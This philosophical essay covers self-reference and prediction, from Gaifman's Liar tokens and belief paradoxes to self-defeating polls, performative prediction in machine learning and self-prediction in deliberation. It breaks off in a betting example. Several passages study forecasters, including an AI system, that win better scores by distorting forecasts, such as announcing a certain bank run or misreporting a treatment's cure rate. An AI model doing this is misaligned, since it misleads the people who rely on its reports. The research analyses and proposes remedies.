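In *Pointers to Truth*, Haim Gaifman (1992) wants to be able to say that the Liar is not true. Suppose line 1 of a page reads "The sentence on line 1 is not true". This is a Liar, so we conclude that it is not true. We write our conclusion on line 2 and find that we have repeated the sentence we just rejected. If truth values belong to sentence types, both lines must have the same value, and we can't state our conclusion. But if Jack says, "What I am saying at this very moment is nonsense," and Jill replies, "Yes, what you have just said is nonsense," most people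 think that Jill is right and Jack isn't, although they seem to have said the same thing.

Gaifman therefore assigns truth values to tokens. His procedure uses three main rules:

1. To evaluate a token that calls another token true or false, evaluate the other token first.
2. If this leads round in a closed loop and no rule gives any token in the loop a truth value, give all of them the value GAP.
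3. If a token outside the loop calls a GAP token true, or calls it false, the outside token is false.

The token on line 1 leads back to itself, so it gets GAP. The token on line 2 leads to line 1 but is not in the loop. Line 2 contains the negation of "The sentence on line 1 is true." By the third rule, the unnegated sentence would be false on line 2, so the negation is true.

Gaifman also applies the rules to a group of speakers. Jack says that either a certain conjecture is true or what Jill says is false. Jill says that what Jack says is true, and Joan says that what Jill says is not true. If the conjecture is true, Jack and Jill are right and Joan is wrong. If it is false, Jack's and Jill's statements form the same loop as the two sides of the postcard, so both get GAP. Joan's statement is outside the loop, and she is right. In Kripke's smallest fixed point, her statement would have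 no value either.

In return, Gaifman gives up the principle that the meanings of a sentence's words, together with the facts those words are about, determine whether it is true. Truth also depends on where the token stands in the network of tokens that refer to one another. Indexicals already make truth depend on tokens, but by changing what a word refers to, whereas "the sentence on line 1" refers to the same thing on both lines. This departure is limited, because apart from ordinary indexicals, which Gaifman handles separately, two tokens of the same sentence can differ in value only if one of them has a gap. Yablo's infinite sequence is harder to handle because it contains no loop for the second rule to apply to. For such cases, Gaifman's last rule assigns GAP to whatever is left over, which he admits isn't the same as discovering why a token fails.

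### "I do not believe this sentence"

Tyler Burge and Michael Caie have written about sentences that concern the thinker's own beliefs. Suppose Rosa considers sentence B, "I do not believe this sentence". She knows her own mind perfectly, so whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it, and whenever she doesn't, she believes that she doesn't. She understands B and draws the obvious conclusions.

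- If Rosa believes B, she also believes that she believes it. But that means B is false, so she believes both B and its negation.
- If Rosa doesn't believe B, she believes that she doesn't. But that is what B means, so she does believe B, which contradicts the assumption.

Rosa can't avoid inconsistency by rejecting B or keeping an open mind, because the second case still applies unless she also believes B. She can be consistent only if her self-knowledge is incomplete or she fails to draw an obvious conclusion.

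Unlike the Liar, B has a truth value whatever Rosa does. It is false if she believes it and true if she doesn't. If she doesn't, her brother can notice this and consistently believe that B is true. But Rosa's state of belief has no fixed point, because believing B gives her a reason to stop, and not believing it gives her a reason to start. Caie argued in 2012 that when it is indeterminate whether something is true, it should also be indeterminate whether a rational person believes it. On that view, Rosa would neither definitely believe B nor definitely fail to believe it. The same difficulty arises for degrees of belief, as in "My credence in this sentence is below ½".

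Bolander raises a similar problem for the block-moving robot that stores its beliefs as sentences. He argues that a robot that trusts its own introspection must accept "I believe S if and only if S" for every sentence S. This is schema T with "I believe" in place of "true", so the robot becomes inconsistent once it can form a Liar sentence about its beliefs. But Bolander's condition is stronger than trust in introspection, because a robot that accepted it would think it believed every truth and no falsehoods. Rosa's case is more troubling because she only needs to think she is right about which beliefs she has.

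Bolander also observes that a change in the robot's surroundings could make its beliefs inconsistent. For example, someone might write "The robot does not believe the sentence on this wall" on a wall. The robot's designers can't prevent this by checking its original beliefs, just as Nixon's listeners couldn't detect the paradox from his words alone.

Knowledge leads to a similar paradox. Consider "Nobody knows that this sentence is true". If somebody knew it, it would be true, since people can know only truths, and then nobody would know it. So nobody knows it, which means that it is true. But we have just proved this, so it seems that we do know it. Richard Montague turned this argument into a theorem in 1963. A theory that includes arithmetic becomes inconsistent if it adds four principles about what is knowable:

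- Whatever is knowable is true.
- That principle is itself knowable.
- The theorems of arithmetic are knowable.
- The logical consequences of knowable things are knowable.

These principles are weaker than schema T, so Montague's theorem is stronger than Tarski's.

Gaifman proposes the same remedy for knowledge and belief as for truth. Suppose line 1 reads "What is written on line 1 is not known by Jill to be true". Jill works out that she doesn't know it and writes the same words on line 2. According to Gaifman, she knows that line 2 is true but not that line 1 is. Rosa could similarly believe a second token of the words in B, but she would have to do so without believing the first, although she understands both and they contain the same words about the same thing.

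### Alice and Bob

In Ismael's example, Alice thinks that what Bob is thinking is true, and Bob thinks that what Alice is thinking is false. The equations are the same as for the postcard, so neither thought can be true or false. But neither Alice nor Bob is thinking about their own thought, and Alice can know exactly what she is thinking without finding anything wrong. If Bob had been thinking that snow is white, her thought would have been true.

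Unlike Rosa, Alice can hold her belief steadily, at least until she learns what Bob is thinking, but her thought has no truth value. This can happen because she picks out Bob's thought with a description, "what Bob is thinking", without knowing its content. If she had to spell the content out, she could never finish, since Bob thinks that Alice is wrong to think that Bob is right to think that Alice is wrong, and so on. Holliday and Pacuit note that logicians and game theorists usually assume that people think about each other's beliefs in terms of their contents. Holliday and Pacuit also analyse a related paradox that Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler discovered about two players' beliefs, and find that it is connected to the paradox about knowledge.

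Gaifman's rules would assign GAP to both thoughts. If Carol thinks that Alice's thought is not true, she is in the same position as Joan, and she is right.

### What semantic descent can do here

According to Ismael, reflexive thought allows a shift up or down a semantic level. Her symbol [I] refers to the sentence that contains it, so the Liar can be written as "[I] am not true". Semantic descent explains how this sentence gets its subject.

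We can check "[I] contain four words" just by counting the words in the sentence. To find out whether a sentence is true, though, we usually have to look at what it is about. From "'Snow is white' is true" we can step down to "Snow is white", and from there to snow. The Liar is about itself, so each step down from it leads back to it. Kripke's grounded sentences are, roughly, the ones for which these steps eventually lead to something that doesn't depend on truth.

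So the problem is in how we represent things, not in the things themselves. A complete description of the chalk in a Liar sentence on a blackboard would be consistent. The contradiction appears only when we apply the word "true" to the sentence and expect schema T to hold.

But semantic descent doesn't supply a truth value, and it even helps produce the paradox. The rule for [I] guarantees S ↔ P("S"), which is the first premise of Tarski's proof when P is "not true". The second premise is schema T. Anyone who accepts [I] still has to restrict schema T or change the logic, and the account of how [I] refers doesn't determine which.

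Gaifman's approach is the closest to Ismael's, although neither makes the comparison. Both require us to say which occurrence of a sentence we mean. If we replace [I] in the Liar with a quotation, we get "'[I] am not true' is not true". This is a new sentence about the old one, like the token on Gaifman's line 2, so on his rules it is true while the original is neither true nor false. But the replacement is supposed to preserve truth value, except where the property belongs to a particular token, as in "[I] am in chalk". Ismael could therefore adopt Gaifman's values only by treating "not true" as another exception.

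Whether Rosa's sentence is true depends on whether she believes it, which she can check. Her difficulty begins after she checks, because what she finds gives her a reason to change her belief.

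## Can a prediction be right once the system it describes has heard it?

A pollster can run into a difficulty like Rosa's with other people's behaviour. Suppose a candidate would get 52 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll. The pollster knows this and announces 52 percent, but some voters react, and the result is no longer 52 percent. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the debate from Morgenstern to two 1954 papers, one by Herbert Simon about elections and one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani about economic forecasts. Both used fixed-point theorems to argue that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance.

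### Allowing for the reaction

A poll can shift votes towards the leading party, which is called the bandwagon effect, or towards the trailing party, which is called the underdog effect. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues link the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness.

Suppose that there is a bandwagon effect, and that announcing a share x produces the share

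f(x) = 0.52 + 0.2(x − 0.5)

Announcing a tie changes no votes, so the candidate gets 0.52, the same as without a poll. Announcing 0.52 produces 0.524, and announcing 0.524 produces 0.5248. To be right, the pollster has to solve x = 0.52 + 0.2(x − 0.5), so the only correct announcement is 0.525. For an underdog effect of the same strength, we replace 0.2 with −0.2. Announcing 0.52 then produces 0.516, and the only correct announcement is about 0.517.

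Grunberg and Modigliani studied the market for a commodity whose suppliers plan according to the price they expect. A published price forecast P changes their expectations, so the actual price is some function R(P). *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that a correct public forecast, with P = R(P), exists if R is continuous and bounded. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that anyone who could predict the market privately, without announcing the forecast, could also predict it publicly, and that the main difficulties of social forecasting are those of private prediction.

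But the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half of the voters who would have joined the bandwagon trust our pollster, the slope is 0.1 instead of 0.2. If the pollster then announces 0.525, the result is 0.5225, and the correct forecast would have been about 0.522. As Palacio-Vera points out, a correct forecast can exist even if no forecaster ever finds it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not even exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This is true even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

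Whether a forecast can be right also depends on how people react to one another. Palacio-Vera divides them into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers are often hermits. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest route, which becomes wrong if too many drivers follow it and congest the route. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast may be possible even when a correct private one isn't. For example, a trusted forecaster can announce either a run or a calm week and be right, even if the bank's accounts give no reason to expect one over the other.

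### Correcting a forecast can make it worse

A pollster who doesn't know the response function might try to find the fixed point by trial and error, always announcing the latest result. This works for both polls above, since each round reduces the distance from the fixed point to a fifth of what it was. It fails if voters react more strongly. Suppose that

f(x) = 0.5 − 1.5(x − 0.5)

except that any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 1 counts as 1. Announcing 0.5 still comes true. But a pollster who starts at 0.52 goes through these announcements:

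0.52, 0.47, 0.545, 0.433, 0.601, 0.348, 0.728, 0.158, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

Each correction puts the pollster on the other side of 0.5 and 1.5 times as far from it, until the limits of 0 and 1 stop the growth. A more cautious pollster could move only halfway from each announcement to the result it would produce. Starting from 0.52, the next announcements would be 0.495 and 0.50125, and the distance from 0.5 would shrink to a quarter of its previous value each time. But because an election happens only once, the pollster would need to run several test polls during the campaign, and voters would have to react to each of them in the same way.

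### Reactions that jump

Simon treated the vote share as a continuous quantity, although votes come in whole numbers. This makes little difference in a large electorate but can matter a great deal in a very small one. If 10,000 people vote and we round the underdog response to the nearest vote, announcing 5,167 votes produces exactly 5,167. But if there is only one voter, who always does the opposite of what the pollster announces, no announcement is correct, because the count can only be 0 or 1.

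Jumps can also occur in large populations, because people often act when a forecast crosses a threshold. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a cutoff. A tiny change in a student's forecast can then make a large difference to that student.

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that Simon misapplied Brouwer's theorem, and that what he needs to prove is not really mathematical. This criticism is fair but limited. Only evidence about voters, not the theorem, could establish that they react smoothly, or that they would react to 52.5 percent in the same way if they knew the pollster had adjusted the figure. But if voters do react in this way, Simon's conclusion follows, which is enough to refute the claim that publishing a forecast always spoils it.

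For reactions that jump, Perdomo instead proposes choosing the forecast at random. Suppose that announcing a probability p gives the event a probability of p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. Every announcement is then off by 0.01. Let the forecaster toss a coin each time to decide whether to announce 0.5 or 0.502. The event then has a probability of 0.51 or 0.492, so the average forecast and the average probability are both 0.501. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn to pass a large set of tests like this comparison of averages, however people react, as long as the outcomes stay within a fixed range.

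However, the forecasts are right only on average. A listener who hears "0.502" and knows how the forecaster works should expect a probability of 0.492. The forecasts can also be almost useless. In this example, the event happens about half the time, and the forecasts barely help predict when. If the forecaster had always announced 0, the event would have happened only 1 percent of the time. That forecast would have been just as far from the true probability, but much better at predicting what happened.

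### A switch that does the opposite

Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if deterministic laws govern it. Suppose a predictor knows the laws and all the relevant facts about a person, the avoider, who wants to prove the predictor wrong. The predictor keeps the prediction secret, but if the avoider has the same information and can calculate equally well, the avoider can repeat the calculation, discover the prediction and do something else.

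David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed, without argument, that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. Each has to work out the result of the other's calculation. Suppose that each therefore needs more steps than the other takes. A predictor with 1,000 steps can predict an avoider with 900, and an avoider with 1,100 steps can outwit that predictor. But the predictor and the avoider can't each have more steps than the other. Even if every predictor would fail against some avoider, it doesn't follow that a single avoider could escape every predictor.

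This reply doesn't help a predictor who has to announce the prediction, because the avoider then has nothing to calculate, so even a simple machine can be the avoider. Ismael, in *The Open Universe*, imagines a bet in which you pay $1 and win $10,000 if you correctly predict whether a deterministic switch will go up or down. But you have to reveal your prediction to the switch, which is programmed to do the opposite. A mechanism of this kind is a *counterpredictive device*.

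The switch's position can be predicted. If you tell the switch "up", a bystander who hears you can write "down" on a card and be right, and so can you. But nobody can give the switch itself a correct prediction, because it does the opposite of what it is told.

In the 2019 paper *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael considers whether such a device could be predicted by the intelligence Pierre-Simon Laplace described, which knows the position and momentum of every particle and can therefore calculate the whole future of a deterministic universe. It seems that this intelligence must be able to predict what the switch will do. But if it has to reveal its prediction, it seems that the switch must be able to make the prediction false.

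In a deterministic world, the complete state at one time and the laws of nature together allow only one state at any later time. This doesn't guarantee that a predictor inside the world can correctly announce to the switch what it will do, so there is no conflict. The predictor is part of the complete state, so the laws and the state of the world a century ago might determine both that the predictor will say "up" at noon and that the switch will go down a second later. The announcement would then be false.

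More information wouldn't help the predictor. If it learned that it was going to say "up", it would know that its announcement would be false. If it then said "down" instead, both what it had learned and its new announcement would be wrong.

Relativity also limits predictors, for reasons unrelated to self-reference. Nothing travels faster than light, so at any moment a predictor can have received signals only from a limited region of the past. Ismael points out that events outside this region can still affect what happens next. Even complete knowledge of the region would therefore leave many futures possible. This limit comes from missing information, whereas the switch would defeat even a fully informed predictor.

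### Ignorance, disturbance and interference

Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, calls the problem with the switch *interference* and contrasts it with two more familiar obstacles to knowledge. If a wall blocks my view of something, I am ignorant of it, but it is there whatever I think. If I let air out of a bicycle tyre while attaching a pressure gauge, I change the pressure I am measuring, but the tyre had a definite pressure beforehand. In interference, the fact depends on the representation, so there is no independent fact for the representation to match or miss.

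A published poll can involve both disturbance and interference. Publication disturbs the system by preventing anyone from observing what the vote would have been without the poll, which is 52 percent in our example. There is also interference, because the pollster is trying to predict the actual vote, which depends on the announcement. Ismael lists election forecasts and counterpredictive devices together as examples, but only the pollster can make a correct announcement, by announcing 52.5 percent. Interference makes a correct announcement impossible only when the response function has no fixed point.

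Her purest example is a computer that answers questions about any physical fact. Suppose someone asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "yes", its answer is false because the displayed word isn't "no". If it displays "no", its answer is also false, because the displayed word is "no". If someone asks instead whether the answer will be "yes", displaying either word would make that answer true. The two questions have the same equations as the Liar and the truth-teller, but here the variable is a word on a screen.

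Banning the question is hard to justify, because it is about an ordinary physical fact, and any other computer could answer it truthfully, as could this one at any other time. Banning phrases such as "the answer to this question" wouldn't work, because someone can describe the same event by its place and time, for example by asking whether the word "no" will appear on the screen in room 12 at noon. A computer that doesn't know it is the one in room 12 can't recognise the trap, just as Perry didn't recognise himself as the shopper with the torn sack.

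If the designers treat the question's answer as neither true nor false, they have no natural place to stop, because the effects of the word on the screen keep spreading. A camera records the word, somebody in the room reads it and tells a friend, and different currents flow through the circuits. Ismael asks whether designers who withhold a truth value from the claim about the word must also withhold one from claims about the recording, the conversation and the currents.

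The argument shows that no rule about the subject or wording of questions will remove the problem. But the computer can avoid saying anything false by displaying "pass", since it would then be true that the word on the screen was not "no". Ismael says that the trouble arises only if we demand a truthful answer to every yes-or-no question.

Ismael holds that because people can act against any prediction of their own behaviour, their future isn't already there for them to know. In one of the commentaries she answers, Zhu objects that this moves without justification from unstable appearances to unstable facts. The bystander's card gives the objection some force, because the bystander can easily know where the switch will go. Ismael agrees that interference depends on how a particular agent's beliefs affect events, but replies that this doesn't make an outside view more accurate, since a complete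 description of the universe has to include everyone who describes it. That is a good reason to count the predictor as part of the world, but a weaker reason to deny that there is a fact about where the switch will go before the predictor speaks.

### Models that change their own data

A similar problem arises in machine learning when a model's forecasts affect the data used to train the next model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky. The higher rate makes them more likely to default.

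Suppose a predicted risk of x leads to an actual risk of 0.2 + 0.2x. If the bank starts by predicting 0.2, 24 percent of these borrowers default. It retrains its model and predicts 0.24, and 24.8 percent default. The predictions approach 0.25, the fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

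A stable model isn't necessarily the one with the smallest error, because a different model would have produced different data. A *performatively optimal* model is one that has the smallest error when we test each model on the data that it would itself produce. For a yes-or-no event, the expected squared error of a forecast x has two parts:

(x − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x))

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and it is greatest when f(x) is ½. The bank can reduce its total error by predicting too low a risk:

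| Predicted risk | Actual risk | Error from inaccuracy | Error from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (stable) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.167 (optimal) | 0.233 | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

The optimistic forecast lowers the interest rate, so fewer borrowers default and the outcome is easier to predict. These numbers come from Perdomo and colleagues' formula for a biased coin.

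Their main theorem gives conditions under which retraining leads to a unique stable model. Roughly, the error must curve upwards strongly enough as the model changes, and the data must not react too strongly to the model. For a single probability with squared error, this means that the response function's slope must stay between −1 and 1. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. One of their examples has the same response function as the ring road, where drivers cause a jam if the announced probability is below ½ and prevent it otherwise. Retraining then produces the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The forecast with the smallest squared error is ½, even though announcing ½ guarantees that there won't be a jam.

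*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) examines whether another method could succeed when the reaction is too strong for retraining. According to the summary in Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a stable model exists if the data change continuously, but finding one is PPAD-hard. A fast general method for finding one would also solve many other fixed-point problems for which nobody knows a fast method, such as finding equilibria in games. The proof that a correct forecast exists may therefore be of little use to someone who needs to find it.

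Mixing several models makes the problem much easier. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition of stability to mixtures, in which the forecaster picks a model at random each time. On the ring road, suppose the radio announces 0.49 on half the days and 0.5 on the other half. Jams occur on all of the 0.49 days and none of the 0.5 days, and the average squared error is about 0.255. If the jams stayed the same, the best single forecast would be 0.5, which would lower the error by only about 0.005, to 0.25. Replacing 0.49 with a number closer to 0.5, but still below it, makes this improvement as small as we like.

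Farina and Perdomo show how to find such a mixture for any reaction, even one with jumps, as long as the error is a convex function of the model's parameters. Their method needs few trial releases, because each tenfold reduction in the remaining gain takes about the same number of extra releases. If the reaction is weak and smooth, the average of the models in their mixture is a stable model. Averaging doesn't work on the ring road, because announcing 0.495 would cause a jam.

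Mixtures let an organisation stop retraining, but they don't give drivers a forecast they can rely on, because the road always jams after a forecast of 0.49 and is always clear after a forecast of 0.5.

### Paying for accuracy

Sometimes a forecaster could announce a fixed point but has a reason not to. A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is *strictly proper* if forecasters who can't affect the event expect to earn most by reporting exactly what they believe. One such rule pays a fixed amount minus the squared error.

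Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this can fail when the forecast affects the event. In their example, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the probability p of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

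The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. We can compare them with the two most extreme forecasts:

| Forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

A forecaster who wants the smallest squared error will announce that a run is certain. That forecast is false, since the bank still has a 5.4 percent chance of escaping one, and it is also the worst forecast for the depositors. A reader commenting on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that the forecaster earns points both for being accurate and for making the outcome more predictable, but proper scoring rules are meant for people who can earn them only by being accurate.

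The problem can arise even when there is only one fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are response functions for which some other forecast scores higher than the only fixed point. If the response function is a random smooth curve, under mild conditions the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except perhaps at the extremes. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 random response functions, the distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

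If there are only two outcomes and the slope of the response function has a known limit, we can design a proper rule that makes the error as small as we like. But the rule has to penalize the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others, so a forecaster might earn millions for accuracy near ⅔ and a few cents for accuracy near ½. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

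One way they describe to avoid the problem is to train the forecaster on outcomes as though its forecasts hadn't influenced them, as retraining does. The forecaster then has no incentive to make the world more predictable. If the process settles, it settles at a fixed point, but the starting point may determine which one. In the bank example, nothing in the procedure favours the fixed point of 0.1, where the bank will probably be safe.

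### Forecasting what would happen if

A forecaster can sometimes avoid interference by making a *conditional* forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a Covid-19 example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Suppose that there are always many infections without social distancing and always few with it, and that the government orders distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above ½. Every unconditional forecast of the number of infections is then wrong, as on the ring road. But the forecaster can announce that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. The government then orders distancing, there are few infections, and the forecast is correct.

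This works only if the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision. If it also frightens people into staying at home, there may be few infections even without distancing, so the conditional forecast may be wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things influence which, and not how strongly, this condition is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists.

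The same idea applies to Ismael's switch. The statement "If you tell it 'up', it will go down, and if you tell it 'down', it will go up" is true and stays true if we read it aloud to the switch. In effect, it gives the whole response function instead of one value. But it wouldn't win the bet, because it doesn't specify which way the switch will go.

Conditional forecasts create a new scoring problem because only one condition occurs. Suppose treatment A cures 50 percent of patients, treatment B cures 25 percent, and a clinic uses whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster reports both rates, so the clinic uses A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. A dishonest forecaster reports 20 percent for A and 25 percent for B, so the clinic uses B, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. Half as many patients recover, and nobody discovers the lie about A because the clinic never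 uses it. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't rule out this kind of manipulation in general.

One of their remedies is to pay the forecaster mainly for cures, with an accuracy bonus too small to make it worth steering the clinic towards the worse treatment. Another is to collect many cases and estimate how much of the squared error comes from inaccuracy rather than uncertainty. The dishonest forecaster then gains nothing by steering the clinic towards B, but the lie about A is still not penalized unless the clinic sometimes uses A despite the forecast.

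## Can an agent know what it will do before it decides?

A pollster has to work out how voters will react to a forecast. People who try to forecast their own next act have to work out how they themselves will react to the forecast, and they can react by deciding what to do.

Suppose Tomas is lying in bed on a Saturday morning, wondering whether to go for a run. His partner, Ines, has seen many such Saturdays. When Tomas has a race coming up, he decides to run on 80 percent of them, and otherwise on only 30 percent. When he decides to run, he does so 90 percent of the time, because he sometimes falls asleep again. When he decides not to, he never runs. He has a race next month, so Ines puts the probability of a run at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Tomas knows everything that Ines knows, but it isn't obvious that he should agree with her.

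### The decision screens off the evidence

In *The Open Universe*, Ismael argues that someone in Tomas's position can ignore evidence like the race and has to answer the question by deciding. Her argument uses a causal diagram, which we can write as

A → B → E ← C, D

B is the decision and E is the action. A is everything in the agent's past that affects the action only by affecting the decision, such as the race. C and D are factors that affect the action without going through the decision. Ismael's examples are mood, hunger, unconscious biases and strength of will. Tomas's sleepiness is another such factor.

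The decision *screens off* A from E. This means that someone who knows the decision learns nothing more about the action from A:

P(E | B, A) = P(E | B)

| Probability that Tomas runs | Race coming up | No race |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows his decision | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Given that he has decided to run | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Given that he has decided not to run | 0 | 0 |

The race makes a large difference in the top row and none in the others.

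But screening off isn't enough for Ismael's conclusion, because Tomas is still in the top row. The air pressure at noon might screen off the pressure at breakfast from the afternoon's weather, but a forecaster at breakfast should still use the breakfast reading, since it's the only one available. Ismael also needs the premise that Tomas can't be wrong about his decision. At the moment of deciding, "I will decide to run" is equivalent to "I decide to run", and the same holds for any other act he might choose. Whichever answer he accepts becomes true, so each is a fixed point, as with the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", but Tomas has reasons to prefer one of them.

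The equivalence holds only at the moment of deciding. If a friend asks Tomas on Wednesday whether to expect him on Saturday, he may not be ready to decide, and then the race is as relevant for him as it is for Ines. Evidence about C and D also remains relevant on Saturday. If Tomas has slept only four hours, and he carries out half of his decisions to run after such nights, then deciding to run makes the probability that he runs 0.5. Ismael accepts this, and notes that people decide to stop gambling, or to leave an unfaithful lover, and then never do it.

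Ismael's replies to commentators, published in August 2025, apply the argument to a series of decisions. She imagines a computer program playing white in a game of chess. It can calculate how a game between two other programs will go, even if one of them is a copy of itself in the same state. When it tries to calculate its own game, it can't predict its first move without choosing it. Black's reply depends on that move, and white's next move depends on the reply. The program could choose an answer to every possible reply in advance, but it would then be making its decisions early, not predicting them.

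Both programs can see the whole board, but Ismael thinks they should assign different probabilities to white's next move, even if they are deterministic. Black should study white's habits, while white should look for the best move.

### Looking outward to find out what one believes

The British philosopher Gareth Evans noticed a similar shortcut for belief in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider armies and alliances rather than my own mind, just as I would if they asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this feature *transparency*, because we look through the question about the mind to the question about the world.

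Alex Byrne defends the step from "It will rain" to "I believe that it will rain", which looks like bad reasoning because rain isn't evidence about anybody's mind. He states it as a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. Applying the rule means reasoning from p, and people who reason from p normally believe it, so the conclusion is true even if p is false. For example, someone who misreads the sky and concludes that it will rain is still right that they believe it will rain.

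Byrne suggests a similar rule for intentions, which leads from "I will do A" to "I intend to do A". Two examples from Elizabeth Anscombe show that the rule needs an exception. "I'm going to be sick" and "I'm going to go for a walk" are both about the speaker's future, but only the second states an intention. The sick person relies on evidence, such as nausea, and Byrne's rule doesn't apply to beliefs based on such evidence. Ismael makes the same distinction in terms of interference, since an intention helps to make itself true.

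Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) explains transparency differently. When I consider whether it will rain, I am making up my mind about the rain. I may treat the answer as my belief because, if I am rational, my reasons determine what I believe. On this account, finding out what I believe is much like deciding what to do.

Liu and Price (2018), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, hold that transparency underlies the claim that people can't predict an act while they are deliberating about it. Tomas can answer "How confident am I that it will rain?" by considering how likely rain is. If he treats "How confident am I that I will run?" the same way, he has to consider whether he will run, which leads him to the question of whether to run.

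Both moves resemble semantic descent, though *The Open Universe* and Ismael's replies don't make this comparison. "Do I believe that it will rain?" is about a representation, and "Will it rain?" is about what it represents, so the thinker has moved down a level. The comparison fits deciding better than believing. The step from "I believe that it will rain" to "It will rain" leads from one thought to another, not to the rain itself, just as dropping "is true" leads from one sentence to another. But if Tomas's thought "I will run" is his decision, then he has reached the thing he was asking about. In the replies, Ismael writes that prediction turns into decision at a "point of degeneracy", and in 2011 she also used "degeneracy" for the fixed points at which semantic descent is possible.

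Even so, a reader can check "[I] contain four words" by counting the words already on the page, but Tomas has no decision to examine until he makes one.

Some questions about belief also can't be replaced by questions about the world. Rosa, who considered the sentence "I do not believe this sentence", can't find out whether she believes it by asking whether it is true, because its truth depends on whether she believes it.

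### Beliefs we act on but would not avow

Christopher Peacocke describes an academic who sincerely says, with good reasons, that degrees from foreign universities are as good as degrees from her own country. But her hiring decisions show that she doesn't really believe it. If she asks herself whether she thinks foreign degrees are worse, she will consider the degrees and answer no. A colleague who reviews her decisions will learn more about what she believes than she can by considering the degrees.

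Moran discusses people who learn about their own attitudes in therapy. A woman might conclude from her behaviour that she is angry with her dead father for abandoning her. When she thinks about her father, though, she finds no reason to be angry. She knows about her anger from evidence, as her therapist does. For Moran, something is still wrong, because her anger doesn't respond to her own view of what her father did.

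Transparency can also produce a belief instead of revealing an existing one. Someone who has never thought about whether Peru has more people than Chile can think about it now and conclude that it does. They then know what they believe now, but not what they believed a minute ago.

Weakness of will is the corresponding problem for decisions. Jean-Paul Sartre described a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop, but finds at the gaming table that his resolution does not prevent him from playing. Suppose he has kept only 2 of his last 10 resolutions. If he considers only his reasons, which all favour stopping, he will confidently tell his family that he is going to stop. If he considers only his record, he will put the probability of stopping at 0.2 and may treat his next visit to the casino as something that just happens to him.

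In Ismael's diagram, part of the record is evidence about C and D, which the decision doesn't screen off, so the gambler shouldn't ignore it. The diagram leaves out the possibility that he changes his mind at the table. He would then be making a second decision between the resolution and the act, and yesterday's resolution never guaranteed what that decision would be. Either way, his record gives him a reason to do something else today, such as leaving his bank card with his sister.

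### A bet on one's own choice

Some philosophers think agents are mistaken to assign any probability to an act they are deliberating about. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in 1977, and Isaac Levi gave the view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". One of Levi's arguments concerns betting, which many decision theorists use to measure credences. If I think £3 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, my credence in rain is 0.3.

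Let's try this on Nina, who is deciding whether to go to a party or stay at home. The party is worth £20 to her and an evening at home is worth £25. A friend offers her a ticket that pays £10 if she goes to the party. If her credence that she will go is 0.3, the ticket should be worth £3 to her, and she should be indifferent about buying it at that price. But Nina controls both the purchase and the outcome:

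| | Without the ticket | With the ticket, at £3 |
|---|---|---|
| Party | £20 | £20 + £10 − £3 = £27 |
| Home | £25 | £25 − £3 = £22 |

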